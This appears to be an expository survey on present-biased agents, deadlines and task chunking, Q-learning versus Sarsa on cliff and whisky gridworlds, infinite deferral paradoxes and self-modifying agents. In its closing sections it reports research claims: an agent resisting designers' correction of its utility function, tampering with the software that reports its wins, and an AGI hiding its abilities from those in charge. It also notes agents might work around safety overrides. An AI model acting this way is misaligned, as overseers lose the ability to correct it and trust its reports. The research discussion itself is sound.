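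A deadline can also be much cheaper than a reward. *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016) describes Alice, who will get one euro for washing the family car. The car gets dirtier, so on day i the job costs her i/50 of a euro, and her b is 3. Each day she prefers to wash it the next day, and on day 50 she gives up. With a deadline on day 16, the job would feel like it cost 3 × 16/50 = 0.96 euros that day, so she would do it for one euro. If her family relied on rewards instead and gave her 100 days, she would wait until the last day whatever they offered, so they would have to pay her six euros.

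Choosing which options to remove is harder than these examples suggest, because an agent may need an option that it will never use. Suppose b = 2 and learning the violin is worth 21. The first lessons require 4 units of effort. After that, a student can practise intensively, which requires 12, or choose an easier course that requires 4 and then 10. At the start, the intensive plan feels like 2 × 4 + 12 = 20, so the student begins. After the lessons, intensive practice feels like 24 but the easier course feels like 2 × 4 + 10 = 18, so the student takes the easier course and finishes. Without the intensive option, the easier plan would have felt like 22 at the start, and the student would never have begun. Kleinberg and Oren, who discovered this effect, point out that it could be either a deception or a harmless illusion that leaves someone glad to have learned an instrument.

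Removing an option can therefore change what a naive agent expects at every earlier node. Tang and colleagues prove that finding a set of removals that gets a naive agent to the target is NP-hard. Albers and Kraft show that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can always find a design that needs at most √n/4 times the smallest possible reward, where n is the number of nodes. Their method guarantees a factor of 1 + √n. For a task with 100 nodes, these factors are 2.5 and 11.

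The problem is hard even when the route is fixed in advance. According to *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024), Oren and Soker proved that deciding whether removing options can keep an agent to a given path is NP-complete, even if steps have only two different costs. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner who must steer the agent through certain critical tasks without making it give up. It gives an algorithm that is efficient when the graph is close to a tree and its paths to the target have few distinct costs.

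A designer can efficiently find the best removals for a sophisticated agent. Such an agent won't choose a step for the sake of a later path it won't follow, so the designer only has to find one good path and remove everything else.

### Rewards along the way

A designer who cannot remove options might place smaller rewards at intermediate points. Tang and colleagues show that minimising the total of these rewards is NP-hard. This holds whether the designer may use only positive rewards, may place them only where the agent will collect them, or may also use penalties.

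Albers and Kraft count only the rewards the agent collects, which lets a designer exploit its mistaken plans. In a second story about Alice, washing the car costs her 1 and cleaning her room costs 6. Her family only wants a clean car, but offers her ten euros if she washes it and then cleans her room. With b = 3, the plan feels like 3 × 1 + 6 = 9, so she washes the car. Cleaning the room then feels like 3 × 6 = 18, so she stops, and her family pays nothing. Albers and Kraft prove that deciding whether a scheme can work without paying anything is also NP-complete.

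Other people can therefore make money from someone who plans as if she will act optimally later. Alice would have avoided this if she had asked herself whether she would really clean the room.

### Splitting the work

The other remedy is to divide a large step into smaller ones. Kleinberg and Oren consider a task that takes 75 units of effort and brings a reward worth 100, and a population whose values of β = 1/b are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the task is a single step, only the 25% of people with β of at least 0.75 will do it. Splitting it into two equal steps raises this to 40%, and splitting it into a step of 25 followed by one of 50 raises it to 50%. With four well-chosen steps, 71% finish. The best split also wastes no effort, because everyone willing to take the first step is willing to take the rest.

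The early steps should be easier because the agent still has the rest of the work ahead of it when it takes them. Halpern and Saraf (2023) reach the same conclusion in *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents*, where steps on the lowest-cost path through a graph are divided into chunks. In their model, the agent can leave for another route after any chunk. If the multiplier b is 2, an undivided step that costs 12 feels like 24. If the step is divided into chunks of 4 and then 8, the remaining work feels like 16 at the start of each chunk. The agent then behaves as if its multiplier for that step were 4/3. Three chunks in the proportions 1 : 2 : 4 lower it to 8/7.

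In the fan with c = 1.9, two chunks would be enough to stop the agent from deferring. Finishing from the start would seem to cost the agent 4/3, less than the 1.9 for deferring, so it would incur a cost of 1 instead of 613. If c were 1.3, two chunks would not help, and the agent would still defer ten times, at a cost of about 13.8. Chunking lowers the multiplier b, which reduces the worst-case cost ratio from bⁿ to the nth power of the lower multiplier. With b = 2, n = 10 and four chunks per step, the limit falls from 1,024 to about 1.9.

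Halpern and Saraf give efficient methods for deciding how to divide steps into a limited number of chunks. This problem is easier than choosing which options to remove, because dividing a step leaves its total cost unchanged and so affects the agent only when it reaches that step. A designer should not divide every step, though, since easier steps on a bad route would tempt the agent to take it.

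These results assume that the designer knows b and can divide the work at any point without adding to it. Someone who needs ten minutes to settle into each chunk would soon be worse off with more chunks. The chunks are also only suggestions, and an agent that ignored them would face the original task.

### Worst cases and actual projects

Like the earlier results about small biases, these theorems show a designer which structures to avoid, but not how common they are. Kleinberg and colleagues left open how sophisticated and partially naive agents perform on average, even on random graphs. The results about computational difficulty matter for large tasks, or for software that has to redesign many tasks. A task with ten arrows has only 1,024 possible sets of removals, and Albers and Kraft show that a computer can quickly check whether a given set works.

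Not knowing the agent's bias is probably a bigger problem in practice. In the three-week course, the deadline works for any student with b up to 3. A student with a stronger bias would drop out after the first week instead of the second, and so waste less effort. Kleinberg and Oren prove that naive agents required to reach the target follow at most as many different paths as the graph has arrows, so a designer can see how a whole population would behave without testing every value of b. Trials are needed to find out whether people respond to deadlines as the model predicts.

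A person's bias may also change from day to day. *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020) describes two extensions of the model, one where the bias is redrawn at random at every step and one where it is known only to lie within some range. In the fan with c = 1.9, an agent would finish as soon as its multiplier fell below 1.9. If the chance of that were 20% at each node, the agent would have only about an 11% chance of deferring all ten times, but its average cost would still be about 91, compared with a minimum of 1.

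## Learning algorithms that assume the best later action

The naive agents in these graphs know every cost in advance. A program trained by reinforcement learning starts without that knowledge and learns by trial and error. At each step it takes an action in its current state, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. Training adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to collect more reward over time. Q-learning, a standard method, values each action as if the best available actions will follow it.

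### Two ways to value an action

Many of these programs keep a table of action values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and then carrying on. After each step, the program moves the entry towards a new estimate, which combines the reward it has just received with the value of what comes next. If action a in state s brought a reward r and led to state s′, the Q-learning update is

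Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum covers every action a′ available in s′. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves, and γ discounts later rewards as δ did in the formula for present bias.

Sarsa, whose name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, replaces the maximum with the entry for the action that the program actually takes next:

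Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum in its formula makes Q-learning a form of possibilist planning. The formula values a first step by the best way of continuing and doesn't account for the chance that the agent will continue differently.

Suppose a short route leads to a narrow ledge, where the right action pays 10 and the wrong one −100. A long route pays 6. At the ledge the agent slips into the wrong action with probability q. (Take γ as 1.) Under Q-learning, the two entries for the ledge settle at 10 and −100. The larger is 10, so the short route is worth 10 and the agent takes it, whatever q is. Under Sarsa, the value of the short route averages over what the agent does at the ledge:

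10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q.

This is more than 6 only if q is below 4/110, or about 3.6%. The earlier formula for p* gives the same threshold, a follow-through probability of 106/110, or about 0.964. If the agent slips 10% of the time, the short route is worth −1 on average, so a Q-learning agent that takes it gets an average of 7 less each time than it would from the option worth 6.

A single fall shows how the updates differ. Suppose the entries for the ledge are already correct, the entry for the short route is 10 and η is 0.1. The agent takes the short route and slips. Sarsa lowers the short route's entry to 10 + 0.1(−100 − 10) = −1. Q-learning leaves it at 10, because the fall is reflected only in the entry for the wrong action at the ledge, and Q-learning updates the short route using the highest entry there.

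More experience therefore doesn't correct the mistake. A Q-learning agent could fall a thousand times and still value the short route at 10, whereas Hu and Zhou's naive agent revised its forecast after observing its own behavior. In this respect, the Q-learning agent is closer to the philosophers' naive chooser, who ignores what he knows about himself.

Q-learning does take account of risks in the environment. Suppose the agent always chooses the right action at the ledge, but ice makes it fall 10% of the time. The falls now count against the right action, whose entry settles at −1, so the agent takes the long route. An onlooker would see the same proportion of falls as when the agent itself errs, but the program records the wrong action when the agent errs and the right action when the ice causes the fall.

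### Cliff walking

The standard demonstration comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, in a passage reproduced in Drake University course material. An agent has to cross a grid from a start to a goal, with a cliff along the direct route. Every step earns a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Both algorithms choose a random action with probability 0.1 and otherwise choose the action with the highest value. The random actions help the agent find better routes that it might otherwise miss.

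Q-learning learns the shortest path, right along the edge, and occasionally falls off because of its random moves. Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning's path would be better for an agent that made no random moves, but Sarsa collects more reward during training. The agent moves at random 10% of the time, and one of the four directions leads over the edge, so each step along the edge carries a 2.5% risk. Over ten such steps, the agent would have about a 22% chance of falling.

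These random moves differ from most slips because the designer can stop them. Sutton and Barto note that if the agent gradually made fewer of them, both methods would learn the shortest path. Q-learning suits an agent that will stop exploring after training, just as possibilist planning suits an agent that will carry out its plans. Such an agent's exploratory falls happen only during training. The agent needs a route that allows for errors only if it will keep making them in use.

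Later course exercises and reruns had the same result. In a lecture from the University of British Columbia (2021), Sarsa chooses the action with the highest estimated value 80% of the time on a small grid with a prize of 10 and a penalty of 100. It learns to start in the direction that avoids the penalty. Zhong, in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem*, reran the original task and again found that Sarsa stayed away from the cliff, though it took more steps.

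### A drink that makes later actions erratic

On the cliff, the agent's actions don't affect its error rate. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which one action raises it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a piece of gold at the end of a small grid, loses 1 point per step, and earns 5 points if it drinks a flask of whisky on the way. Drinking raises its exploration rate to 0.9 for the rest of the episode, so nine moves in ten are random. Since some random moves go the right way, the agent then moves in its chosen direction about a third of the time. Drinking the whisky is a mild form of self-modification, much less drastic than an agent rewriting its own policy.

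Drinking is a mistake, because a drunk agent takes much longer to reach the gold. The Q-learning rule, though, adds 5 for the drink and assumes the agent will then take the best path to the gold, which is as short as before. Leike and colleagues predicted that Q-learning would drink and Sarsa would not. They attributed the difference to Sarsa being an on-policy method, which learns the value of the policy it is following, and Q-learning being an off-policy method, which can learn about the best policy while following another.

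To test the prediction, Leike and colleagues used Rainbow, an algorithm that replaces the table of values with a neural network. They trained one version with the Q-learning update and another with the Sarsa update, for a million steps each. Before drinking any whisky, both versions explored at a fixed rate of 0.2. The Q-learning version drank the whisky and scored lower, while the Sarsa version learned to avoid it. They trained each agent 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of runs, so their averages make training look more reliable than it was.

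Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several steps before it applies the maximum. With three steps, the Q-learning version quickly learned to avoid the whisky, which would have spoiled the demonstration, so the experimenters limited it to one step. With the extra steps, the agent's estimate of the whisky's value reflected some of its drunken wandering. A Q-learning agent can therefore partly avoid the problem if its updates include more of what it actually did.

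### When something changes the chosen action

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, repeated the whisky test and found a different explanation for the result. They extended the usual model of reinforcement learning with a rule that gives the probability of each action, given the state and the agent's policy. The action the agent carries out can then differ from the one its policy chose. The rule can represent noise in a robot's motors, damage that makes some of its actions unreliable, or errors that appear when engineers compress a policy to fit on cheaper hardware.

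In the usual model, several definitions of a good policy are equivalent. Langlois and Everitt prove that they are no longer equivalent when something changes the agent's actions.

- **Reward maximisation** picks the policy that brings the most reward in practice. A policy meets this standard if and only if it is optimal with the changes to its actions included. Evolution strategies work this way. They try out many policies and keep variations that score well, without asking why.
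- **Bellman optimality** is the standard behind Q-learning. Each action's value is its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The rule that changes actions appears nowhere in these equations, so their solution is the best policy for a world in which the agent always does what it chooses.
- **The virtual policy value** replaces the best next action with one drawn from the agent's policy as written. The policy must also pick the action with the highest value in every state. The solution is again the best policy for a world without changes.
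- **The empirical policy value** uses the next action as the agent actually carries it out. For any given policy, it gives the true value of taking an action and then continuing with all later errors included. But the agent still picks its current action as if nothing could change that one.

The last two standards correspond to two versions of Sarsa. Ordinary descriptions of the algorithm don't distinguish them, because they assume that the agent carries out the action it selects. Langlois and Everitt tested both, along with Q-learning and an evolution strategy, on a smaller version of the whisky grid:

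| Standard | Algorithm | Allows for later errors | Allows for an error in the current action | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No | Yes |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No | Yes |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | No |

Each algorithm behaved the same way in every run. The rerun differed somewhat from the original. A random move does less harm on a small grid, so Langlois and Everitt biased the drunk agent's random moves away from the gold. The results confirm which algorithms account for the drink's effect, but not how much they would gain by doing so in a less contrived task.

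Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, yet it drinks the whisky as Q-learning does. The distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms, which Leike and colleagues relied on, therefore doesn't predict which agents will drink. That depends on which later action the algorithm uses in its estimate. Virtual Sarsa uses the action its policy would choose if it were sober, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes after drinking. Cliff walking could not have revealed this difference, because the random moves there are part of the agent's policy and nothing alters them afterwards, so both versions of Sarsa would count them.

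Another of their tests shows that Empirical Sarsa does not always maximise reward. The agent chooses once among three levers worth 1, 0 and −1, but the mechanism tends to pull whichever levers the policy makes least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa learned always to choose the lever worth 1, and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to choose the worst lever 65% of the time and the best only 2%, which made the mechanism more likely to pull the best, and it averaged 0.55. The task has only one step, so Empirical Sarsa has no later errors to take into account.

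Empirical Sarsa's standard can also be impossible to meet. In an example from Langlois and Everitt, one action gives a reward of 2 and ends the task, another gives −2 and ends it, and a third gives 1 and lets the agent choose again. The discount factor is 0.9. If the policy is certain to choose the third action, the second is carried out instead. As long as the agent might choose otherwise, the third action looks best, since taking it once and then collecting the 2 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. But if the agent becomes certain to choose it, the next choice will bring −2, and the action is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. The agent should then take the 2, but that makes the third action look best again, so no policy is best by its own estimates.

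Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge on the values for a world in which nothing changes the agent's actions, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Virtual Sarsa must also phase out its exploration. Empirical Sarsa converges under the same conditions if its standard has a solution. Ordinary random exploration doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep trying every action, because whatever changes its actions may also stop it from trying some of them.

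An algorithm that allows for errors is better when the errors come from the agent's own faults. For example, lifting a heavy load could damage a robot's gripper and make it drop things later. If the robot's values assume that the gripper will always do what the policy chooses, the robot has no reason to avoid the lift. But when people override an agent's actions to keep it safe, they may prefer an algorithm that doesn't account for the overrides when it learns values, because it gives the agent no incentive to work around them.

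Designers can sometimes choose between these outcomes by choosing what the program records. If it recorded the move the drunk agent chose instead of the move it made, Q-learning would treat the stumbling as a feature of the grid, like the ice on the ledge. Langlois and Everitt point out that it would then learn to avoid the whisky. This works only if the change to the agent's move depends on what the policy would choose in the current state, not on what it would choose in other states.

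### Planning for one's own errors

A designer can also keep the maximum and build the errors in around it. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, look for the best policy for an agent that will follow it only part of the time. With probability α, the agent instead acts on some fixed policy, for instance by moving at random. The value of what comes next is then

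(1 − α) × (the highest next value) + α × (the average next value under the fixed policy).

At the ledge, the agent chooses randomly between the two actions with probability α = 0.2, so it slips 10% of the time. The value of the short route is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 − 100)/2 = −1. An agent using Sarsa would learn this value and take the long route. George John proposed a similar method in 1994, as did Michael Littman and colleagues in 1997.

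Shani and colleagues show that this is the same as solving an ordinary problem in which the errors are part of the environment. It can therefore also be done by running Q-learning and crediting each result to the action the agent chose, even when a random action replaced it.

Shani and colleagues prove that if an agent trained like this has learned the best policy for one error rate, it does at least as well with that policy when the error rate falls. But the policy may no longer be the best one. At the ledge, an agent that planned for slips and then stopped slipping would keep taking the long route and getting 6, when it could now get 10.

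They also give a limit on how far the agent falls short of a perfect one, with its errors included:

αL/(1 − γ) + 2(1 − α)γd/(1 − γ).

Here L is the most value that one action from the fixed policy could lose if perfect play followed, and d is the error in the agent's estimated values. As α grows, the left-hand term grows and the other shrinks, because the agent acts on its own estimates less often and errors in them do less harm. A larger α lowers the total only if L is less than 2γd, which means a random action does little harm compared with the agent's mistakes about values. At the ledge, the right action is worth 10 and a random one −45 on average, so L is 55 and the limit allows a large loss.

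Allowing for errors can make an agent too cautious. In one experiment by Shani and colleagues, the goal lies on the far side of a maze, beyond a narrow passage next to a cliff. With α = 0.3, the best policy for an agent that allows for its own random moves is to stay on the near side and never reach the goal. The agent did better when they reduced α to 0.1 in and around the passage. The same change did not help ordinary Q-learning. Similarly, a sophisticated agent that declines a worthwhile task because it expects to fail gains most from becoming more reliable at the step where failure does the most harm.

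In larger tests on five Atari games, the version that credits the chosen action outscored a standard Q-learning program in four. It scored 2,686 against 1,720 in *Frostbite* and 12,846 against 9,049 in *Riverraid*, but 392 against 402 in *Breakout*. The version that averages over the random moves did less well, and scored below the standard program in *Frostbite*. Shani and colleagues chose games in which one wrong move can end play suddenly, as on the cliff, so the results probably overstate the benefit for games in general. Only 1% of moves were random during training, and 0.1% in testing.

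Other methods are designed for the worst errors instead of average ones. Tessler and colleagues proposed two models in 2019, summarised in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025). In the first, there is a fixed probability that an adversary's action replaces the agent's. In the second, the agent carries out a blend of its own action and the adversary's, which suits continuous actions such as steering. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) describes both as ways to keep performance stable when a system trained in simulation encounters unexpected disturbances in the real world.

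The two kinds of caution can lead to different routes. Suppose the agent slips 5% of the time at the ledge, and half of its slips are falls and half are harmless stumbles that leave it with 6. On average the short route is worth 9.5 + 0.15 − 2.5 = 7.15, so the agent should take it. An agent that assumes every slip will be a fall values the short route at 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 and takes the long one. Preparing for an adversary makes sense if the agent doesn't know how bad its slips will be, but it loses reward if they are mostly harmless.

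*Neetyabhas* (2026) applies the blended model to public policy, where the errors are people breaking a lockdown or refusing a vaccine. It warns that its version, which uses neural networks, has no theoretical guarantees.

All these methods need some estimate of how often errors will happen. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) tested what happens when that estimate is wrong. Its planners simulate many possible futures, with a setting for how far reality might depart from the simulation. Planners with a low setting did better when execution was at least as reliable as assumed, but their success rate fell sharply when it was less reliable. Those with a high setting were more consistent. In this test, every planner that allowed for error did better than the ordinary one, even when the allowance was the wrong size.

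### Training one policy and running another

Developers of language models now face a problem much like Langlois and Everitt's compression case. During reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers, often at low numerical precision to save computation, while another calculates how to improve the model. *EPRO* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two programs can give different probabilities for the next word even with the same parameters. An update that improves the policy under training may therefore worsen the policy that generates the answers. The mistake has the same form even though these methods aren't Q-learning, because training can optimise a policy that the system doesn't carry out.

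The training software also cannot measure how each update changes the low-precision policy without running that policy again, which would take extra time and memory. Wang and colleagues predict the change instead. They take the probabilities that the low-precision version gave when it last produced answers, multiply each by the factor by which the training version's probability has changed since then, and adjust the results to sum to 100%. Suppose there are only two possible next words, and the low-precision version gave the first a probability of 40% while the training version gave it 50%. If an update raises the training version's figure to 60%, the prediction for the low-precision version rises to 50%.

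The prediction gets worse as the model moves further from the last point at which the program observed both versions. Wang and colleagues prove that the larger the possible error, the smaller the update that is guaranteed to help. They can't measure the error directly during training, so they use the spread of the changes in the training version's probabilities as a sign of error, and weaken updates where that spread is large.

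They tested the method on four language models with 1.7 billion to 30 billion parameters. It had the highest average score across seven sets of mathematics problems for all four models. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 36.7%, compared with 33.7% for the next best method. For the smallest model, it led by only half a percentage point, and other methods did better on five of the seven sets. The margins of error come from repeating the evaluation three times, so they don't show how much the scores would vary if Wang and colleagues trained the models again.

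## Endless deferral and how much later error a design can tolerate

In the economists' models, people put things off because they have a present bias. An agent without this bias can also wait forever if waiting always leads to something better.

Suppose an agent can stop at any step, and stopping at step n earns a reward of n/(n + 1). It would get 1/2 at step 1 and 2/3 at step 2, but it gets nothing if it never stops. At every step, stopping one step later would earn slightly more, so the agent keeps waiting and gets nothing. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a 1983 example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever, so its owner would always do better to drink it later.

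This agent makes the possibilist planner's assumption. It values waiting by what it could get at the next step, and ignores the fact that it will wait there too. But predicting its own choices would not help it much, because acting sensibly on any prediction would make the prediction false. Backward induction can't be used because there is no last choice to start from. Suppose the agent predicts that it would stop if it reached step 50. That makes sense only if it would never stop after step 50, since any later stop would give it more. But if it reached step 51 and expected never to stop after that, it would stop at once and get 51/52. So it should not stop at step 50, and the same argument applies to every other step. If the agent instead predicts that it will never stop, it should take the 1/2 now.

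Having a last step prevents endless deferral. With 100 steps, the agent waits for the last one and gets 100/101. A small penalty for delay also prevents it. Suppose the opportunity has a 1% chance of vanishing between one step and the next. At step 9, waiting one more step is worth 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.9, the same as stopping, and from step 10 onward stopping is better.

The agent could also settle for any payoff within 0.01 of the limit of 1, and so stop at step 99. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) adopts a rule of this kind for choices with no best option. An agent that chooses one step at a time would also have to follow the rule at step 99, even though waiting one more step would give a slightly higher payoff.

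### Satan's apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a man in Purgatory to whom God offers two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. When the man is about to leave Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. God repeats the offer every evening and the man always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell. The paper attributes his mistake to judging each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

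They then describe someone who doesn't make that mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. She may keep any finite number, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the pieces are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and each is worth its size to her. Leaving the Garden is worth −10 to her. Satan makes the offers faster and faster, so he finishes within two minutes. Eve gets 0 if she takes nothing, about 0.999 if she takes the first ten pieces, and 1 − 10 = −9 if she takes them all.

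Suppose Eve is sure that her choice about one piece will not affect her choices about the others. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will lose the Garden anyway and may as well have this piece too. If she is going to take only finitely many, taking this piece does no harm. Either way she is better off taking it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and loses the Garden. She can foresee this before she starts, but her predictions give her no reason to refuse any piece. A sophisticated agent, by contrast, avoids Akerlof's eight-month delay because predicting its later choices gives it a reason to act now.

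Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is perfectly rational and that her trouble is that she cannot bind herself. If she could irrevocably commit to taking a million pieces and no more, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in the Garden. Just planning to stop after a million would not work, because she would then have the same reason to take the next piece. To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, who each decide about one piece and cannot coordinate. Adviser 37 cares only about Eve and can't influence the other advisers, so he should tell her to take piece 37.

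Eve's choice also changes if one decision influences the next. If taking the first piece would lead her to take them all, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But this influence has to be extremely reliable. Suppose she refuses the first piece but keeps a one-in-ten-million chance of accepting each later one, independently of the rest. Over infinitely many offers, she is practically certain to accept infinitely many pieces, a point Arntzenius and his co-authors credit to Jamie Dreier. The same small chance of accepting each piece would also defeat an attempt to bind herself.

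Meacham distinguishes two possible meanings of binding. It could be an extra option, like Ulysses's ropes, that takes the agent straight to the result of a plan, or it could be the willpower to carry out whatever plan she makes. He argues that Arntzenius and his co-authors must mean the extra option. If Eve always follows standard decision theory, willpower can't help her, because a plan to refuse the next piece would require her to violate the theory when Satan offered that piece.

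Meacham also rejects the general principle that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if only agents who can't bind themselves suffer it, partly by comparing it with a similar defence about mixed acts, which leave a choice to chance. The principle would also apply to Newcomb's problem, in which a nearly perfect predictor puts a million dollars in one box if she expects a person to take only that box, and nothing if she expects him to take a second box as well, which always holds a thousand dollars. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, since their choice can no longer change the contents, and they usually get only the thousand. If they could bind themselves before the prediction, they would commit to taking only the first box, so under the principle their smaller winnings wouldn't count against their theory. Both sides in the dispute over Eve can accept that she would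 do better if she could bind herself, but they disagree about whether the theory is to blame when she can't.

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* traces the trouble to a sudden drop at infinity. As an agent makes more of the choices in a sequence, the value approaches a limit, but making all of them is worth much less than that limit. Eve's payoff gets closer to 1 as she takes more of the apple, but it is −9 if she takes all of it. Similarly, the other agent gets closer to 1 the later it stops, but gets 0 if it never does. A 1% discount removes the second drop, because the payoffs from very late stops then shrink towards 0 too.

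### The procrastination paradox

The procrastination paradox replaces the apple with a button. It involves an infinite sequence of agents, one for each step, and each can press the button or leave it. An agent gets 1 if it or any later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will.

This can leave the button unpressed forever, though it looks safe because an agent that can't count on a later press presses the button itself. The first agent can reason that the second will either press the button or leave it because it has proved that a later agent will press it. If the second agent's proofs are reliable, someone presses the button in both cases, so the first agent can leave it. The second agent reasons in the same way about the third, and so on, so every agent leaves the button after proving that somebody will press it.

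Each proof depends on the next, and the chain never reaches an agent that presses the button. The same problem arises if the agents compare values instead. If an agent doesn't press, its position is worth as much as the next agent's. If v is the value of every position, the only condition on it is v = v, which any number satisfies. The agents can all consistently believe that v is 1, although its true value is 0.

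Logicians have a more precise account of what has gone wrong. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Kurt Gödel's work implies that a consistent theory of ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own soundness, although it may be able to prove the soundness of a weaker theory. An agent might therefore trust a successor that relies on a weaker theory than its own, and that successor might trust one that relies on a weaker theory still. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about such chains. If each theory in an infinite sequence extends the usual axioms of arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. This means that none of them is true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and they can be true only of structures with extra "numbers" that come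 after all the ordinary ones. The button press that the agents' theory predicts could therefore come at one of these extra steps, which no agent ever reaches.

One repair is to make the chain finite. The first agent could use a theory strong enough to support trust in 100 successors, and each successor could use a theory that supports trust in one fewer. The last agent couldn't trust another agent to press the button, so it would press the button itself. But somebody has to choose the number of successors at the start.

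Discounting is a simpler solution. If each step of delay reduces the value of a press by 1%, the value v of waiting forever must satisfy v = 0.99v, so v is 0. Pressing now is worth 1 and pressing later is worth at most 0.99, so the first agent presses. Random slips also help here, although they were harmful in Eve's case. If each agent had a one-in-ten-million chance of pressing the button by accident, someone would almost certainly press it eventually, after ten million steps on average.

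A comment on the Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* expresses doubt that we should expect correct answers to infinite decision problems, since so many ways of reasoning fail on them. This is fair for the infinite version of the button problem, because real projects end. But a finite line of agents can make a similar mistake if they overrate their successors. Suppose 100 agents each leave the button for the next, all believing that the last is certain to press it. If the last agent actually presses it only 70% of the time, the others have given up a certain value of 1 for an expected value of 0.7.

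### Agents that rewrite themselves

Everitt and colleagues concluded that an agent's ability to change its own policy is harmless if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current goals. They prove this by working forward from the first step. Suppose the agent's initial policy is perfectly optimal, counting everything that later policies would do, and a proposed new policy would act worse than the original after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero chance, so this flaw lowers the new policy's expected value. For example, a policy that would lose 5 after an observation with a 1% chance is worth 0.05 less, before discounting, and a perfect optimizer would not install it. Any policy the agent does install must therefore act as well as the original would have, and the same argument applies to the next change.

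The proof assumes that the agent knows what every change would do to its later behaviour and that it discounts the future at a constant rate. It also assumes that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on the changes themselves, which means nothing rewards or punishes the agent merely for rewriting its code. Everitt and his co-authors let the agent make any change at any time, which is more than a real system could do, so their result also covers less capable agents. But the result applies only to situations that the agent reaches, and a later policy might behave badly in situations that never arise.

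In their example, a program that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum. If it judges the change by its current utility function, it refuses, because its next version would have no reason to win. If it judged the future by the utility function it would have then, it would make the change. An agent that assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions has a different weakness. Everitt and his co-authors prove that it is indifferent between keeping its policy and replacing it, so it might damage its own circuits for no gain.

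"Harmless" here means harmless by the agent's original goals. The agent will also resist designers who want to correct a mistaken utility function. The theorem does not rule out the chess program tampering with the software that reports whether it has won.

The assumption of constant discounting matters because an agent that doesn't discount at a constant rate may want to change its own goals. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) discusses an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). On Monday, it knows it will have to choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. It values these at 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so it wants to wait for the 30. But on Tuesday it values them at 16 and 30/2 = 15, so it would take the 16.

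If the AGI foresees this, it can commit itself to waiting by editing its utility function on Monday so that the weights become 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the edit. On Tuesday m is 1, so the two rewards are again worth 8 and 10, and the AGI waits.

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why even an AGI that saw the problem might not edit its preferences, at least at first. Its designers might have made the edit impossible, or it might dislike changing its goals. It might control its later self in some other way, for example by making that self less intelligent, so that its safest choice would be to follow the old plan. It might also want to hide its abilities from the people in charge of it, or have something more urgent to do. Finally, time passes at different rates for travellers at high speed or near a black hole, so "days since the edit" might not have a single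 meaning. Miller and Yampolskiy don't estimate how likely any of these reasons is to apply.

### When the first choice is only nearly optimal

No real agent is a perfect optimizer. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak keep the model that Everitt and his co-authors used, but allow the agent's first choice to be worth up to ε less than the best one. That choice includes which policy to install next, and its value includes everything that later policies will do. They prove that the agent's expected loss from step t onward is at most

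min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

where γ is the discount factor and utility at each step lies between 0 and 1.

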